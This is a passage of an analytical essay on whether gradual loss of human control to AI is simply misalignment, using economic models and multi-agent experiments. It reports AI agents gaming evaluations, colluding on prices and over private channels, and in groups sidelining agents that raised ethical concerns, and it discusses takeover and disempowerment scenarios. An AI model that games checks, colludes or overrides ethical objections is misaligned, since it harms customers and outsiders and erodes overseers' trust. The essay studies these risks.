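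### Human interests as an outside standard

The remaining target is what is good for people, such as health, safety and enough to eat, whether or not they ask for it. It applies to firms, states, markets and civilizations, and it can include people not yet born, who cannot vote or shop. It also stays the same if AI changes what people want.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, use a standard of this kind. They want an economy that provides enough for everyone without damaging the environment beyond what it can safely bear. By this standard, the economy is already misaligned. Humanity has crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", which are limits scientists have proposed for pressures such as climate change, and billions of people can't meet their essential needs.

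Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, call today's economies and states "fairly aligned". The two groups are judging much the same economy, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether it broadly gives people what they want. A cheap flight gives the passenger what they want but also adds to climate change, so both descriptions can be true.

O'Neill and colleagues also argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too. This does not follow directly, because companies train AI systems on text and particular tasks, and an economy can influence which systems they sell without making growth a goal of the systems themselves. The food story suggests a simpler route, in which a firm that wants low costs gives that goal to its buying system.

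Anyone who adopts an outside standard has to say which interests count and defend that choice to people who reject it. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity's interests are neither well defined nor consistent, because promoting one group's interests often harms another group. A standard limited to a few basic needs avoids some of this conflict, since almost everyone agrees that hunger is bad for people.

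But a short list may give the wrong result for the food story. If the imported food is just as healthy and leaves families with more money, the food supply could meet their basic needs better than before, and the standard would count it as aligned despite the referendum. A defender of the reduction claim can avoid this by adding an interest in controlling one's own future to the list. Control transfer then counts as misalignment whatever else happens, but only because the defender wrote it into the standard. The defender would still have to explain why control matters to people who are well fed and content.

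### War, pollution and the charge of emptiness

If people choose the target after seeing the result, they can call almost anything misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes this criticism of how researchers talk about AI systems. Some use "misalignment" to mean a departure from a stated target, while others use it for harmful results in general. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so it is easy to say after a bad result that nobody intended it. Misalignment then risks becoming "a catch-all explanation for failure" that no evidence could count against.

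Großmann imagines an AI system that in 2000 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, it would have done what people wanted. If transformers went on to cause great harm decades later, someone who judged only by results would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along. He prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. On his view, results do not prove whether a system was aligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

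The danger is greater with whole societies because they rarely have a stated target. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) uses "structural misalignment" for the risk that investment, computing infrastructure, technical capability, productivity and regulation develop at different speeds or under unequal conditions of power. This may be a useful warning to governments, but parts of an economy can move at different speeds without anyone failing to get what they want. "Misalignment" therefore means something different here than it does in the reduction claim.

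War is a good test of how much the reduction claim covers. The governments that fought in 1914 each had purposes and goals, but Europe as a whole had neither, so the war was not a misalignment of Europe with its purpose or goals. It was a misalignment with Europeans' preferences if most of them would have preferred a peace that was available, and it was clearly a misalignment with human interests.

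Pollution is a less straightforward case because people want both clean air and the things that factories make, and they may knowingly accept some smoke in exchange. Pollution is misaligned with their combined preferences only beyond the amount they would accept. O'Neill and colleagues use a different standard, under which pollution is misalignment once it crosses an environmental limit, even if every living person is happy with it.

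The two targets that suit a civilization make misalignment a very broad category. The category can still be useful, as "illness" is for doctors, but it doesn't fully describe a particular case, just as "illness" doesn't fully describe measles. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* adds that war, colonialism and environmental destruction are persistent features of human behaviour, not deviations from it. If that is right, civilization was never aligned, so the arrival of AI cannot have made it misaligned.

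Kulveit and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree. They accept that societies that depended on people have produced abhorrent results, including genocide. But they argue that people still had some influence over those societies, and that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. AI could remove both limits. This claim is about change over time, and evidence could count against it.

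To test it, researchers would have to set the target beforehand and predict that results will get worse as reliance on human work falls. Before the ministry in the food story automated anything, for example, researchers could have written down that no household should go short of food and that a policy that wins a referendum should take effect within five years. Each year, they could have recorded how many trained buyers the country had and what share of food contracts people settled themselves. If the number of buyers fell to almost nothing and referendums still took effect on time, the prediction would be false.

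The result depends on which target the researchers choose. If they had chosen low food prices, they would have seen fifteen years of improvement as reliance on people fell, and rejected the prediction. Someone who chose a target after the referendum could have reached either verdict. Edelman and colleagues suggest an arrangement that would force a choice in advance, at least for individual services. An intermediary would negotiate with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users, and the company's pay would depend on how much those users benefited, so the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a benefit before the service began.

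The prediction is also hard to test because reliance on people might fall a long way with no ill effects before results suddenly get worse. A supporter of the theory could use this to explain away decades of good results, so the prediction should include a rough estimate of how far reliance must fall before that happens. Results could also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a drought, so researchers would need to compare several countries or industries. The dispute over oil and democracy comes closest to such a comparison so far, and it remains unsettled.

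### What remains of the reduction claim

How much of the reduction claim holds up depends on what the market or civilization is supposed to be misaligned with, and on whether the claim is meant to redescribe the loss of control, classify it or explain it.

| Target | Redescription | Same class as misaligned AI | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed purpose | For firms, states and some markets | Yes, for those systems | Only through an institution that failed |
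| Goals of a group agent | For firms and states | No, if the agent has merely lost the ability to act | No |
| Combined preferences | For any system, if the preferences give a target | Only if the class also includes war and pollution | Only with a mechanism that passes a test |
| Human interests | For any system | Only if the class also includes war and pollution | Only with a mechanism that passes a test |

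Departure from a designed purpose is the closest parallel to AI misalignment, because in both cases something people made departs from what they made it for. But if people lose control because a ministry strayed from its founding purpose, an institution has failed the public. That supports the hidden-failure view, and we don't need to blame society as a whole to explain it.

Only combined preferences and human interests can support a claim that an entire civilization is misaligned. Under either standard, describing the loss of control as misalignment is easier to defend than claiming that misalignment explains it. Even if the prediction about human work came true, the loss of dependence on people would explain the loss of control, and "misaligned" would describe the result. Redefining system-level misalignment to include the loss of dependence would imply that the 1980s version of the country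 was not misaligned at all, even though its people disliked losing their farms just as much.

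## Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

In the food story, every AI system serves its principal, yet the country gets a food supply that most of its people reject. The story is too complicated to show exactly when this happens. A model with ten firms and some arithmetic is easier to check.

### Ten firms and one decision

Each of the ten firms decides irrevocably whether to give an AI system authority over its business. Each AI system serves its firm perfectly, so component alignment holds. Delegating earns the firm a benefit, b, of 3, but imposes a cost, c, on all ten firms, including the one that delegates. The cost might come from fiercer competition or from the loss of human skills that the whole industry used to share.

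Whatever the other firms do, a firm that delegates gains b − c, so it delegates whenever b is greater than c. Once all ten have delegated, each firm ends up with b − 10c, which is a loss if b is less than 10c. If b is 3, then for any c between 0.3 and 3 the firms follow the pattern Parfit described, in which each makes its own best choice and all end up worse off than if none had delegated.

Suppose c is 0.5. The first firm to delegate gains 2.5, and the other nine lose 0.5 each. Once all ten have delegated, each has lost 2, though none would have lost anything if none had delegated. But a firm that held out alone would have lost 4.5, so each firm has reason to regret that the others delegated, but not that it did so itself.

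If c is 0.2, the firms delegate for the same reason, but each ends up gaining 1, so all ten prefer this to where they started.

We can add twenty outsiders, who own no firm and have no say in whether firms delegate. If c stays at 0.2 and each outsider loses 0.2 for every firm that delegates, the firms still gain 10 in total, but the outsiders lose 40.

| Cost c | Outsiders | Result for each firm | Total for firms | Total for outsiders | Total for everyone | Firms still under human authority |
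|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | −2 | −20 | None | −20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | None | +1 | +10 | None | +10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Twenty | +1 | +10 | −40 | −30 | 0 |

In every row, the AI systems do the same thing and human authority disappears, but whether the whole is misaligned depends on c and on who is counted. When c is 0.2 and there are no outsiders, control transfers completely and everyone affected prefers the result, so there is no system-level misalignment. That conclusion holds only if the numbers include everything these people care about.

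The verdict can also depend on how individual interests are combined. If each outsider lost only 0.02 per delegating firm, the outsiders would lose 4 in total and the firms would still gain 10. Delegation would then lose a vote by twenty to ten, but it would pass a test based on total gains and losses.

Making the decision revocable would not by itself prevent the losses. Even if the firms could take their authority back at any time, each would still leave its AI system in charge, because a firm that withdrew alone would give up 3 to save 0.5. But after seeing the losses, the ten firms could agree to withdraw together, which they could not do if the decision were irrevocable.

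The model leaves out repeated play, contracts and regulation, any of which could change the result. Suppose the firms play repeatedly, the amounts are per round, and nobody knows which round will be the last. With c at 0.5, a firm that delegates first gains 2.5 in that round. If the other nine respond by delegating, it loses 2 in every later round, so a firm that cares enough about the future will hold back. One impatient firm could end this restraint. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes a similar point about price collusion, which is harder to sustain when some firms are less patient than others, because the impatient ones have more reason to undercut the rest.

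The firms could also sign a contract under which any firm that delegates pays a penalty of more than 2.5. Or a regulator could charge each delegating firm for the harm it does to everyone else. With c at 0.5, the charge would be 4.5 and no firm would delegate. With c at 0.2 and no outsiders, the charge would be 1.8, and all ten firms would still delegate because each gains 2.8 by doing so. Including the outsiders would raise the charge to 5.8, and no firm would delegate. The charge leads to the better total in each case, but to set it the regulator has to know c and decide whose harm to count.

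### Two economic theories of delegation

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect real firms to behave like the ten in the model. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying that a machine has done it properly. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, but verification doesn't, because it takes human time. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that automates such a task keeps the gain while much of the risk falls on others, so it makes sense for the firm to deploy AI without checking its work. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality.

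They also expect the supply of people who can check the work to shrink. Experts learn their trade by doing routine work when they are young, and fewer will learn it if machines do that work. Today's experts are also turning what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. AI systems can share the same blind spots, which limits how well they can check one another, though firms may be tempted to use them that way. They call the end point a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but little of it is what people wanted. The country in the food story loses its human buyers in much the same way.

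However, the AI systems in this theory do not serve their firms perfectly. They meet measurable targets while violating intentions that people can't measure. Component alignment therefore fails, and the owners cannot afford to check for the failure. This gives some support to the hidden-failure view as well as to the reduction claim, since the systems themselves do the bad work, although the market creates the incentive to deploy them unchecked. Catalini and colleagues propose several remedies, including public investment in verification, as well as liability rules that make firms pay for the risks they create. Liability would do roughly what the regulator's charge does in the ten-firm model.

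*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) assumes that the AI agents are misaligned. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the profit the firm can expect to keep and its own score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity until one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it would add to the score.

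Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more valuable, so the agents divert less than they otherwise would.

A second force pushes the other way. Diversion raises the chance of a common disaster that would destroy most of what the economy produces. The disaster would reduce the firms' profits but not the agents' scores, so the more likely it is, the less an agent gives up by diverting.

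In one numerical example, each firm has one unit of capacity, and the agents can end up diverting about 0.03, 0.35 or 0.87 of it. By Pinter's formula, the chance of disaster is about 14 percent at the lowest level and about 99 percent at the highest. The middle outcome is unstable because small errors in the agents' expectations grow. The agents have the same goals in all three outcomes, but the more diversion they expect elsewhere, the more they divert. Knowing every agent's goals is therefore not enough to predict which outcome the economy will reach.

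Misaligned agents can also form an economy that works. If the agents care only slightly about the score, they divert nothing, because diverting even the first unit would lose too much profit. Their misalignment may therefore never show in the economy as a whole. The ten-firm model is the reverse case, in which the whole economy has a fault that none of its parts has.

The regulator's charge can also lower people's overall welfare. In Pinter's example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry raises welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it, because a charge in either changes investment in both. More verification does not always help either. If all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their reason to divert. Moving money from AI capacity into verification can work better.

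These results show what could happen in a simple economy with convenient numbers. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates led to a single outcome with little diversion. He treats this as an exploratory exercise, and AI models are a questionable source on how far AI can be trusted.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can test part of the question directly by comparing a group made of copies of one AI model with the same model working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Most of the team work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

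In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers modelled the requests on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. In the group version, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. In the single-agent version, one agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the discussion. The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles, and the false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

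With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the proposals against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more requests, which raised their scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the groups an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

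The agents' messages suggest how this happened. A manager split up the job, and agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered ethics. Some agents in the groups did raise concerns by email, but the other agents ignored them and then stopped including them in the correspondence. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the plan without comment.

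The gap depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models, though one already scored poorly on ethics when working alone and the other had trouble following the instructions for group work. The Opus 4.5 results give some support to the hidden-failure view, since better training of each agent removed most of the problem in two of the three settings. Supporters of that view still have to explain the news task, where better training improved the groups and the single agents equally.

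The groups arguably served their clients better than a single agent did, since a client who asked for profit got a more profitable plan. But they did less to protect borrowers, patients and readers, whom Anthropic's principles are partly meant to protect. These people are in the same position as the twenty outsiders in the ten-firm model.

Agents can also influence one another without any division of labour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, set up groups of fifty copies of a model, each of which supported one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported, and asked it to choose again. They studied nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, and one formula fitted almost all the results. The probability that an agent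 picks the first opinion is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, which ranges from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the opinion it leans towards 69 percent of the time. If all the others support the opposite opinion, it does so only 4 percent of the time. A group that starts with the opposite opinion will therefore tend to keep it, even though every member leans the other way. When β is 2, a group can get stuck like this if h is below about 0.27. If h is larger, the group eventually moves to the opinion its members lean towards.

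By this calculation, groups built from Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for a Gemini model and 30 percent for a ChatGPT model. Temporary pressure could have a lasting effect. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of fifty discussing how to classify gender, the group switched sides and did not switch back after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

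In this study, a group counts as misaligned if it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start, whether or not that opinion is good, and even if the choice is between cats and dogs. The agents had no memory and saw only a list of who supported what, with no arguments. We can therefore learn little about human values from the study. But it does show that identical agents can settle into opposite collective states depending on where they begin, as also happens in Pinter's economy.

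Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, studied private communication between agents working in teams with a shared goal, such as assigning software jobs, transferring hospital patients or scheduling meetings. In tests of nineteen models, the researchers gave two ordinary members of a team a private channel and compared the result with a team that had only a public one.

With eleven of the models, the pair did better relative to its teammates when it had the private channel, although nobody had told it to pursue its own interests. For only two of the models, an AI judge found clearly more collusion in what the agents wrote. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own interests, both counts rose to fifteen models.

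Eleven out of nineteen is weak evidence by itself, because any improvement above zero counted. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to score above or below zero, eleven or more would score above it about a third of the time. In one of the private messages, an agent just tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Without instructions to collude, the pairs had little effect on the team's joint result. Großmann cites the study as evidence that private communication can reduce a group's performance even without such instructions, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

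Pricing is closer to the ten-firm model, because each agent works for a different firm. Economists worry about autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes as algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested for it in a simulated market with four firms. In each of 200 rounds, an AI model set each firm's price after seeing the prices of the last twenty rounds. The instructions were to maximise the firm's long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation or undercutting. The agents could not communicate.

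In this market, the price would be 1.33 if the firms competed fully and 2.05 if they acted as a monopoly. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lower each rival's to 0.08. Keeping prices high therefore requires each firm to pass up an immediate gain, as the ten firms would have had to do to save themselves.

Lee measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit the firms captured. When all four used Claude, they captured 79 percent on average over twenty runs, compared with 72 percent with Gemini and 24 percent with DeepSeek. Firms using GPT captured none, but their customers did not benefit, because the average price drifted up to 2.62, above the price that would maximize a monopoly's profit. In four of the twenty Gemini markets, the price stayed at its opening level of 3.00, and the firms earned less than half of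 what they would have earned by competing. Their agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The Claude firms earned more than twice the competitive profit on average, so their agents served them well, at their customers' expense. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, and these agents exchanged no messages, so a supporter of the no-failure view could say that every firm and every agent met its standard. In the frozen Gemini markets, by contrast, the agents failed their own firms through lack of skill.

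Lee also mixed the models, which lets us compare the parts with the whole directly. Firms in all-Gemini and all-Claude markets captured 76 percent of the extra profit on average, but firms in a market with two of each captured 92 percent. The four models averaged 40 percent in single-model markets and 2 percent when they shared a market. These differences are only suggestive, because none of the seven mixtures differs significantly from its parts after Lee corrects for multiple tests. Lee also used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

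*Institutional AI* (2026) adds the regulation that the ten-firm model leaves out. It studies AI agents that choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. According to Lee's summary, telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement mechanism outside the agents did.

### Does alignment compose?

A property composes if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. For example, a box of heavy books is heavy. Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, citing the experiments on AI organisations, conformity and private communication. He concedes that these experiments differ in how they define alignment and that none first shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Lee's study doesn't show that its agents were perfectly aligned either.

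The experiments show that testing an agent alone is a poor substitute for testing the group, since the same model can behave quite differently alongside other agents. They also show some of the ways this can happen, such as when a manager splits up a job so that no agent considers the ethics of the whole. They can't prove that perfectly aligned agents would form a misaligned group, but anyone who expects such agents to avoid these problems needs to explain why.

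In the ten-firm model, each AI system is perfectly aligned with its firm by assumption, yet all ten firms lose when c is 0.5. This counterexample refutes the claim that aligned components always produce an aligned whole, but we can't infer from it how often real economies resemble the model.

One reply is that alignment can be defined for the group, so that researchers ask whether the agents stay aligned as a collective as well as whether each one is aligned. Großmann thinks this is an important extension but says that it moves the problem without solving it. If a developer uses a model's alignment to justify releasing it, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. Needing a second guarantee for the group shows that the first did not cover those interactions. The group will then have to deal with people, institutions and other groups, which will require a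 third guarantee.

This series of guarantees ends beyond firms, markets and states, at a whole that includes every person and every machine and so has no outsiders to harm. A defender of the reduction claim can therefore accept that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. The defender can even argue from this that someone has to judge the whole directly, since things can go wrong between parts that work. But the defender still has to say what the whole should be aligned with, and nobody can test a civilization in advance.

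Another reply is to demand more of each part. In the ten-firm model, each AI system cares only about its own firm. Suppose instead that each had what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment and weighed everyone's gains and losses. With c at 0.5, such a system would decline the authority it was offered, because the total cost of 5 would exceed its firm's benefit of 3. With c at 0.2, it would accept if there were no outsiders, since the total cost would be 2, but decline if outsiders raised the cost to 6. Aligned parts would then make an aligned whole in all three cases. But when c is 0.5, each firm would have to tolerate an AI system that turned down a private gain of 2.5, and a rival with a less scrupulous system could take that gain for itself.

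Even AI systems that all care about everyone may not produce the best outcome together. For example, two systems that care only about the public good might run the food warehouses of neighbouring regions. They exchange orders in an old format, and a better one becomes available. The public gains 10 if both use the new format, 6 if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different ones, because the orders get lost. Switching alone would make things worse, so they may both keep the old format indefinitely, although both would prefer the new one. The problem is that they have no arrangement for switching together. They could solve it by agreeing on a date to switch, unless the choice of format was irrevocable, in which case they would have had to talk before either of them chose.

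## Whether people can lose control of a system that serves them well

In the ten-firm model, when delegation costs each firm only 0.2 and there are no outsiders, the firms lose authority over their businesses but nothing is misaligned. If the same thing could happen to a whole society, people would lose control of a system that gives them what they want, and the reduction claim would be wrong about that society.

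### What people need to be in control

Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. It also excludes luck, so someone who plans to win the lottery and happens to win isn't in control.

People can control a system without directing every part of it. A delivery company, for instance, can deliver parcels on time without deciding when each driver brakes. People could therefore hand a lot of work to AI and keep control of what they care about. But they could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if fake evidence made with AI overwhelmed the courts.

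Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for control:

1. People must be able to set goals and change them. A parliament that cannot pass any bill has lost this ability. A traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road, and so misses a flight, has failed to use it.
2. They need a working control loop, which means finding out what is going on, deciding what to do about it, and acting. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings contributed to the loss of the aircraft.
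3. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard.
4. The goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, at least where the two meet. A delivery company needs its drivers to aim to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company whether they also want to learn the guitar.

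Only the fourth requirement involves a clash of goals. A thermostat in a blizzard can be set to exactly the temperature the owner wants and still fail to keep the room warm. Even ample capacity may be useless if it can't be applied where it is needed, as when an army has plenty of troops but can't move them to where the enemy attacks.

The food story contains both kinds of failure. The farms stayed closed after the referendum because the chains' and families' AI systems were still pursuing low prices, despite the voters' choice. If every chain and family had put local farming first, their systems could have placed orders with new farms. But if the voters had wanted to run the food supply without AI, the plan would have failed even if everyone had agreed on it, because too few people still knew how to buy food wholesale.

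Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the four requirements overlap. If a department keeps pursuing a goal that no longer helps its organisation, observers can describe this as either a failure to reset the goal or a misaligned goal. Chin and colleagues even describe an overwhelmed supervisor who does nothing as misaligned with the goal of oversight, although the trouble began because the work was too complex for one person. A defender of the reduction claim can therefore redescribe some failures of control as clashes of goals.

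The defender can also reply more easily that alignment, in the broad sense, depends on results. Nobody wants a freezing room, so the heating is misaligned whether or not any goals conflict. The reduction claim can therefore be true even if control fails in several ways. A counterexample has to involve people who get what they want and still lack control.

### Comfortable people who cannot change course

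Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of their economic scenario *relative disempowerment*. In this version, people stay rich from investments or government payments but lose their say over what the economy produces. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into AI operations, such as building huge computing facilities and running calculations unrelated to human purposes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and media have helped many of these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, spread their knowledge more widely and strengthen ties between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states where they live. Human culture might likewise flourish beside a much larger culture that AI systems produce. They call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself",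 but add that people would be far less able to steer how culture develops. The comparison fits the outcome better than the way it would come about, since Indigenous peoples lost their land and political power largely through conquest.

A small change makes the food story a case of this kind. Suppose the imported food is so good that seventy percent of voters choose to keep things as they are. They get what they voted for, but they would have got the same imported food if they had voted for the farms.

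Chin and colleagues formalize this by writing f(g, s) = yes if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. People control a goal g if they have some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. The voters have such a system for keeping the imported food but none for bringing back the farms, so at best they control only the first goal. But if the imported food will arrive however they vote, it is a foregone conclusion, and they don't control that goal either.

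*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes three ways AI could disempower people. *Domination* means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, with enough to eat, friends and something meaningful to do. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization. The paper assumes that AI systems seek power, so it isn't about losing control through AI's success, but the last two definitions in particular don't depend on what the systems are trying to do.

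The voters who like their food are not incapacitated, and they may be better able to live well than their grandparents were. But they would be disenfranchised if they lost control of the rest of the economy and the state as they have of the food supply. Bales explains how people can gain one kind of power while losing another. Domination always disempowers somebody, but one person's ability to do things can grow without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients can also do more than before.

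*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) treats control and alignment as separate problems. This gives four possible outcomes for an extremely powerful AI system, depending on whether people control it and whether it is aligned.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| People in control | The AI promotes human flourishing | The AI sometimes acts against people's interests, but they can correct it |
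| People not in control | The AI improves human welfare | The AI acts against people's interests and they cannot stop it |

They rank an aligned AI that people cannot control as the second-best outcome, ahead of a misaligned one that people can correct, although they accept that humanity would in many ways lose its agency. This ranking relies on the AI staying aligned. If it stopped being aligned, people would have no remedy, whereas people who had kept control could still correct it. The table also concerns a single AI system, and including an outcome in it does not guarantee that the outcome is possible for a whole society.

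Kulveit and colleagues themselves treat relative disempowerment as part of a misaligned economy. They call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses. For example, someone in this rich economy who wants to restore a forest might be unable to because AI operations have taken the land. The case therefore counts against the reduction claim only if people's loss of influence hasn't stopped them from getting anything they want. That is more plausible for the food supply than for everything that everyone might want.

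Such comfort also may not last, since on the theory of implicit alignment there is less incentive to look after people once the economy no longer needs them. Losing control could make misalignment more likely and harder to correct, but it is not itself misalignment and could happen years earlier.

### A handover that people choose

Suppose each town in the country votes in turn on whether to permanently hand its food supply to AI systems. Honest advisers explain that nobody will be able to reverse the decision. Every town votes yes, and for decades the systems deliver what the advisers said they would. Most voters therefore get what they voted for, including the handover.

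Delegating can be a way of gaining control. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which someone has to give up control of the details to keep control of the larger result. A manager who lets researchers choose their own methods may get better research. But the manager can still change or end the assignment, while the towns used their control to give up that ability.

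Bales raises the possibility that humanity might, in a sense, still direct civilization after dying out, if AI systems went on carrying out a plan that humans had drawn up. A will similarly settles who gets someone's property after they die. On this view, the towns remain in control through the decision they made. However, control as Chin and colleagues define it includes the ability to change goals, and the dead cannot change a will, even if the heir turns out to be dishonest.

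Consent matters for a different reason, which Bales illustrates with an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it, so it would be wrong to say that the coach disempowers them. The towns' voters also agreed and benefited, so they have little ground for complaint. But players can usually leave a team, and their agreement means more because they renew it by staying.

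A girl born in one of the towns a year after the vote never agreed to the handover. If she grows up content with the food, she is in the same position as the comfortable voters. If she would rather the town grew its own, the food supply is misaligned with her preferences, and that misalignment began about twenty years after the town lost control. The defender could say that it began with the vote, because the handover already conflicted with what she would later want. But then whether a contented town's food supply is misaligned depends on what people who don't exist yet will want, which nobody in the town can know.

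### When people come to want what they get

Großmann calls it *performative target shift* when an AI system influences the preferences and values by which people later judge it. In his example, people who deal with AI all the time may gradually become more willing to accept AI systems that act on their own.

Something similar could happen with food. The shopping systems buy what is cheap, children grow up eating it, and fifteen years later most people prefer imported tomatoes to the local ones their parents miss. The food supply is then aligned with present tastes but badly misaligned with those of fifteen years earlier.

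The systems' records may make this look like a free choice. Großmann describes research on predictive policing, in which software sends more officers to an area, the officers observe more crime there, and the software then sends even more officers. The researchers showed that this can happen even if the officers' observations are accurate wherever they go. Similarly, a shopping system that mostly offers cheap food will accurately record that families mostly buy cheap food.

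Tastes changed long before AI, sometimes for the better. Großmann mentions views on gender and sexuality that were common a few decades ago and that many people now reject. Such changes can happen without anyone losing control. Chin and colleagues count a gradual change of goals as a failure when the new goals are unattainable or get in the way of higher ones, as when researchers set out to publish good work and end up trying to publish as much as possible. A family that still wants to be healthy but has come to love food that makes it ill would fit this description. The test helps less if the family's deepest aims have changed too, because the new tastes then no longer conflict with a higher goal.

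Bales notes that shaping what people want is a way of exercising power over them. He doesn't count it as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

A simpler test is whether people could go back if their tastes changed again. They have lost little control if the local farms are still open and shoppers just don't want what they grow. But if the farms and the trained buyers are gone, people are stuck in the same way as the comfortable voters, and their new tastes make them less likely to notice. A shift in preferences is therefore a weak counterexample to the reduction claim by itself, but a stronger one when people have also lost the means to change course.

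### A dictatorship in human hands

A dictator might instead run a country with AI systems that do exactly what he asks. He and a few families would live in luxury, while most people would be poor and afraid. The country would be badly misaligned with what most of its people want, but the dictator could change its course at any time, so power would not have passed from people to AI.

Under Bales's definition, humanity is not disenfranchised when civilization follows the whims of a single human, because a human still decides. Chin and colleagues insist that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. A dictator can set goals for the country and achieve them while his subjects cannot, but the subjects have lost control only if they once had it.

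People in a dictatorship may still have some influence to lose, because dictatorships have also depended on their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence led governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after about two generations. A dictator with automated police and officials would have less need to invest in either. His subjects would then lose their influence to him, which would be a concentration of power in human hands rather than control transfer.

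The reduction claim doesn't imply that every misaligned society has lost control to AI, so the dictatorship doesn't directly contradict it. But under the claim, control transfer is nothing more than misalignment, so nothing would distinguish the dictatorship from an equally miserable country run by AI systems. The dictator's subjects might care a great deal about the difference, since a dictator can be overthrown and will eventually die.

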